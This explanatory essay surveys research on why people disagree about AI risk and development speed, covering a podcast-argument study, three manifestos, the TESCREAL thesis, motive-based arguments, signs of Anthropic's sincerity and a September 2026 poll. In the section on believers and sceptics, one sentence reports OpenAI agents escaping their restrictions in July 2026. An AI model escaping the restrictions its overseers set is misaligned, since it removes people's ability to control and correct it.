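Trump, Thiel and Amodei all defend their policies as the lesser evil, but they disagree about how fast AI should be developed. Sacks and Amodei both start from the race with China, but only Amodei wants to slow down. It is therefore hard to infer a person's policy from the argument they use. Some researchers have tried to find out which premises divide the two sides, while many critics think the disagreement is really about money.

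### Where optimists and pessimists part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026. They used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind each one. The models sorted the premises into facts about the present, forecasts, causal claims, value judgements and definitions. Speakers often leave premises out, so the models also filled in those an argument needed to make sense. About 42% of the value judgements were unstated.

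For existential risk, the researchers paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them. The researchers then used the models to look for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. The table compares how often each kind of premise appeared with how often it was the root of a disagreement. Definitions make up the small remainder.

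| Kind of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal claims | 29% | 40% | 29% | 38% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% | 19% | 48% |
| Present facts | 39% | 19% | 34% | 8% |
| Value judgements | 17% | 11% | 16% | 7% |

The AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and says that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy replies that nobody gets a second chance after extinction. The argument about jobs is similar. Optimists expect new work to keep replacing lost work, as it has in the past, while some pessimists think this pattern won't hold for AI.

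If people mostly disagree about causes and forecasts, better evidence could bring them closer together. But Koçak and colleagues also cite a project in which opposing experts talked for months and hardly changed their minds, even though it also found that values were not the main problem.

The study is weaker evidence about how fast people want AI development to go. The guests were discussing how dangerous AI is. As the earlier example based on Bostrom's work shows, two people can agree about that and still want to launch superintelligence 30 years apart because they disagree about whose lives count. An interview that never raises this choice will not reveal the disagreement. The sample also comes from a single podcast, whose host chooses the guests. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but that check did not cover how the models classified disagreements.

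### Three manifestos

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three camps on four dimensions. *The Problem*, by Yudkowsky and Soares's institute MIRI, represents people who fear extinction, and Andreessen's manifesto represents accelerationists. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critical scholars, who focus on harm that AI already does.

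| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The future | Superintelligence wipes out humanity unless governments stop it | Technology brings growing abundance | Technology serves marginalised communities |
| Who should lead | Governments acting together | Entrepreneurs and markets | The communities that technology affects |
| Science and technology | Capable of great progress or extinction | The solution to every material problem | Never politically neutral |
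| Human agency | People have a short time left to prevent disaster | People can build, or get in the way | People can organise and refuse to build harmful systems |

Oldenburg and Papyshev find determinism in all three texts, including DAIR's, which explicitly rejects it. In their reading, each text presents the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy it proposes. They would prefer governments to judge policies by observed results.

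"Determinism" seems too strong a word for this. A doctor who says a patient will die without an operation is not a determinist, and neither is an institute that expects extinction unless governments act. But the study identifies a common habit of presenting one disaster and one way to avoid it, which excludes modest measures such as a 60-day wait between models. With only one text from each camp, it cannot show how common the habit is. Its own recommendation also has a problem, because nobody could use the observed results of an extinction to improve the policy.

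### Believers and sceptics

Before people argue about whether advanced AI will be good or bad, they have to believe that it will matter a great deal. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, call those who believe this transformationalists and those who doubt it skeptics. They identify three questions that divide them:

1. Can something that is not alive be intelligent, and could people tell if it were?
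2. How far ahead can anyone predict technology, and how much of the past should they use?
3. Will innovation accelerate, continue steadily or stagnate?

The third depends on whether new ideas arrive faster than new obstacles. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, in which growth speeds up and then levels off, but thinks the next technology always begins a steeper one. The forecaster Theodore Modis thinks progress as a whole is also an S-curve. The first half of an S-curve looks much like endless acceleration, so it is hard to tell from past growth who is right. Sceptics can also misjudge where a curve will level off. In 2005 Modis expected internet use to level off at about 72% of people, but in the United States it is now around 92%.

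Economists have given sceptics better evidence. By one estimate, research productivity halves every 13 years, so the world must double its research effort in that time just to keep progress steady. AI could offset this decline by doing research itself. If it doubled the world's effective research effort in a year, that would make up for 13 years of decline.

Fisher and Severini say that science cannot prove the answers to any of the three questions. That may be true of the first, but that question matters little to how fast frontier AI should be developed. The OpenAI agents that escaped their restrictions in July 2026 did so regardless of whether they count as intelligent. There is also early evidence on the third question, such as METR's finding that AI help had nearly doubled the pace at which Anthropic's models improved.

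The two camps do not match the split between speed and caution, since Trump and Sanders are both transformationalists. Fisher and Severini argue that transformationalist beliefs tend to be self-fulfilling, because companies and states that expect artificial general intelligence will do almost anything to get it first. If so, a warning that superintelligence is close could speed up the race it was meant to stop.

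### Do the two sides share an ideology?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that accelerationists and people who fear extinction hold related ideologies. The acronym in the title of their 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL bundle*, stands for seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of these movements broadly hope that technology will let people or their successors become far more capable and perhaps settle the galaxy. Gebru and Torres argue that the two sides agree that artificial general intelligence will determine whether that happens and disagree only about how to build it. Fisher and Severini summarise the paper as arguing that techno-optimism rests less on science than on a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics.

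Shared people and funding link eugenics, transhumanism, effective altruism and AI organisations. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was president of the British Eugenics Society. In the 1990s, Bostrom and Yudkowsky both wrote for the Extropians' mailing list, and Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. Thiel helped fund Yudkowsky's institute. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent effective altruist, invested heavily in Anthropic.

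Gebru and Torres also infer from links like these that the movements form a single ideology, that this ideology explains why companies want to build artificial general intelligence, and that it continues the eugenics of the last century. The evidence for these claims is weaker. Eugenicists also founded much of modern statistics, but we can't infer from this what a statistician believes today. Companies have an obvious commercial reason to build machines that can do any job. In a 2023 reply to an earlier version of the thesis, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh compared it to a conspiracy theory and pointed out that transhumanism has had many left-wing supporters.

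People who share funding can also reach opposite conclusions. Thiel now offers Yudkowsky as an example of someone who might be the Antichrist. The category covers both Verdon's accelerationism and Yudkowsky's proposed ban, so we cannot use it to predict what its members will recommend.

A weaker version of the thesis is easier to defend, namely that people who disagree about everything else may still encourage each other to treat superintelligence as the only important subject and neglect the harm AI does now. Gebru and Torres would rather developers built systems for specific purposes, which engineers can test properly. That would end most frontier development, so a person can think talk of superintelligence is mostly fantasy and still want to stop the companies trying to build it.

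### Arguments from motive

Many participants explain their opponents' views by what those opponents stand to gain. In a 2023 essay that Fisher and Severini quote, Andreessen divided people who warn about AI into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists", by which he meant chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture, which means getting regulators to serve the industry they are supposed to control. Yet he had also called loss of control over AI a legitimate worry that people were exaggerating.

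Critics on the left share the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but says his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was leading the AI race and preparing to go public. He writes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

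People who want faster AI development have financial interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, which could lose money if governments slowed them down. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells AI chips. According to AP, Senator Elizabeth Warren said Huang's conduct showed why Congress could not trust him when he argued against regulating his business.

A motive can make someone's advice less informative. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that the world needs a slowdown. An adviser with nothing to gain from a slowdown would recommend one 90% of the time if it were needed and 10% of the time if it were not, so that recommendation should raise our estimate to 90%. If the adviser would profit from a slowdown, and so would recommend one 60% of the time even when it was unnecessary, our estimate should rise only to 60%. The motive is a reason to discount the advice but not to believe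 the opposite, so our estimate should not fall below 50%.

Who makes an argument matters even less when people can check it for themselves. Amodei's claim that a fixed waiting period slows fast research more than slow research is arithmetic, and would be just as true if a rival had made it. The source matters more for his claims about what happens inside Anthropic, because outsiders have to rely on his word or an inspector's.

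It is also unclear whether Anthropic would benefit from a slowdown, which could protect its lead but would also delay the products it hopes to sell. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes one post that mocks Amodei for wanting to slow competitors so that Anthropic stays ahead, and another that says he wants them to wait while Anthropic catches up. If critics would take it as proof of selfishness whether Anthropic is ahead or behind, their accusation does not depend on the evidence.

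A wish to protect one company's lead also cannot explain why employees of its competitors agree. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed the July statement. However, all four companies might benefit from rules that kept newcomers out.

Considering people's interests is most useful for judging the details of a proposal. Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent if they earned a fifth as much as the employees sitting next to them, since many would eventually apply for jobs at the company. That is a reason for the government to employ the evaluators and pay them well, even if everyone at Anthropic has the best intentions.

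### What would show sincerity

In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha sees Amodei as someone who feels obliged to describe what is coming, and doesn't believe he is trying to slow down competitors. But this is an impression of Amodei's writing, and conduct is better evidence, especially when it would require too great a sacrifice from someone who didn't mean what they said.

| What Anthropic or Amodei did | Would a company that cared only about its lead do this? |
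| --- | --- |
| Called for mandatory tests like those Anthropic already does | Yes, because the rule would cost its rivals more |
| Planned to test a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve the next | Probably, since the wait is short and the company can drop it |
| Delayed its next model by at least six weeks | Perhaps, if the model was late anyway |
| Proposed that companies stay liable for harm even when they follow the new rules | Less likely, because it would gain from legal protection |
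| Named AI companies as a source of danger | Less likely, because this invites regulation of Anthropic too |
| Dropped its promise to pause | Yes |

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes the proposal on liability and says that Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him calling it "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to rank such companies among the main risks. On the other side, HotAir repeats a claim that Anthropic's lobbyists circulated a draft law covering any model trained with more than about a hundredth of the computing power that frontier models use. If the claim is true, the law would burden many smaller companies, although Amodei says he supports regulation that falls entirely or mainly on frontier companies.

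Anthropic could give stronger evidence of its sincerity by making a promise it could not withdraw, such as giving an outside body the power to stop its training runs. Similarly, an accelerationist investor who is sure that AI is safe could accept full liability for any disaster that his companies cause, since he should expect to pay little. But sincerity would not show that either side was right, because people can be honestly mistaken about how dangerous AI is.

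### What the public thinks

The AP-NORC poll mentioned earlier, conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026, asked 2,140 American adults whether AI technology in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. The total for "about right" comes from the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

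| | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| About right | 27% | Not given | Not given |
| Too slow | 8% | Not given | Not given |

More than half of Republicans disagree with the president's view that AI should not slow down. About eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China, the administration's main reason for speed.

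The question was about AI in general, so someone who was worried about their job or tired of chatbots could answer "too fast" without having any opinion on frontier models. The answers might have been different if the question had mentioned possible downsides of a slowdown, such as delayed cures or a Chinese lead, or if it had mentioned extinction. The interviews also began the day after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, when AI was in the news.

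People under 30 were more worried than people over 60, which fits Bostrom's result that the young have more reason to wait. But the difference may also be because young people worry more about finding work.

The poll also gives little support to anyone who claims to speak for the public on AI. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% of adults chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans, and 39% said they trusted neither.
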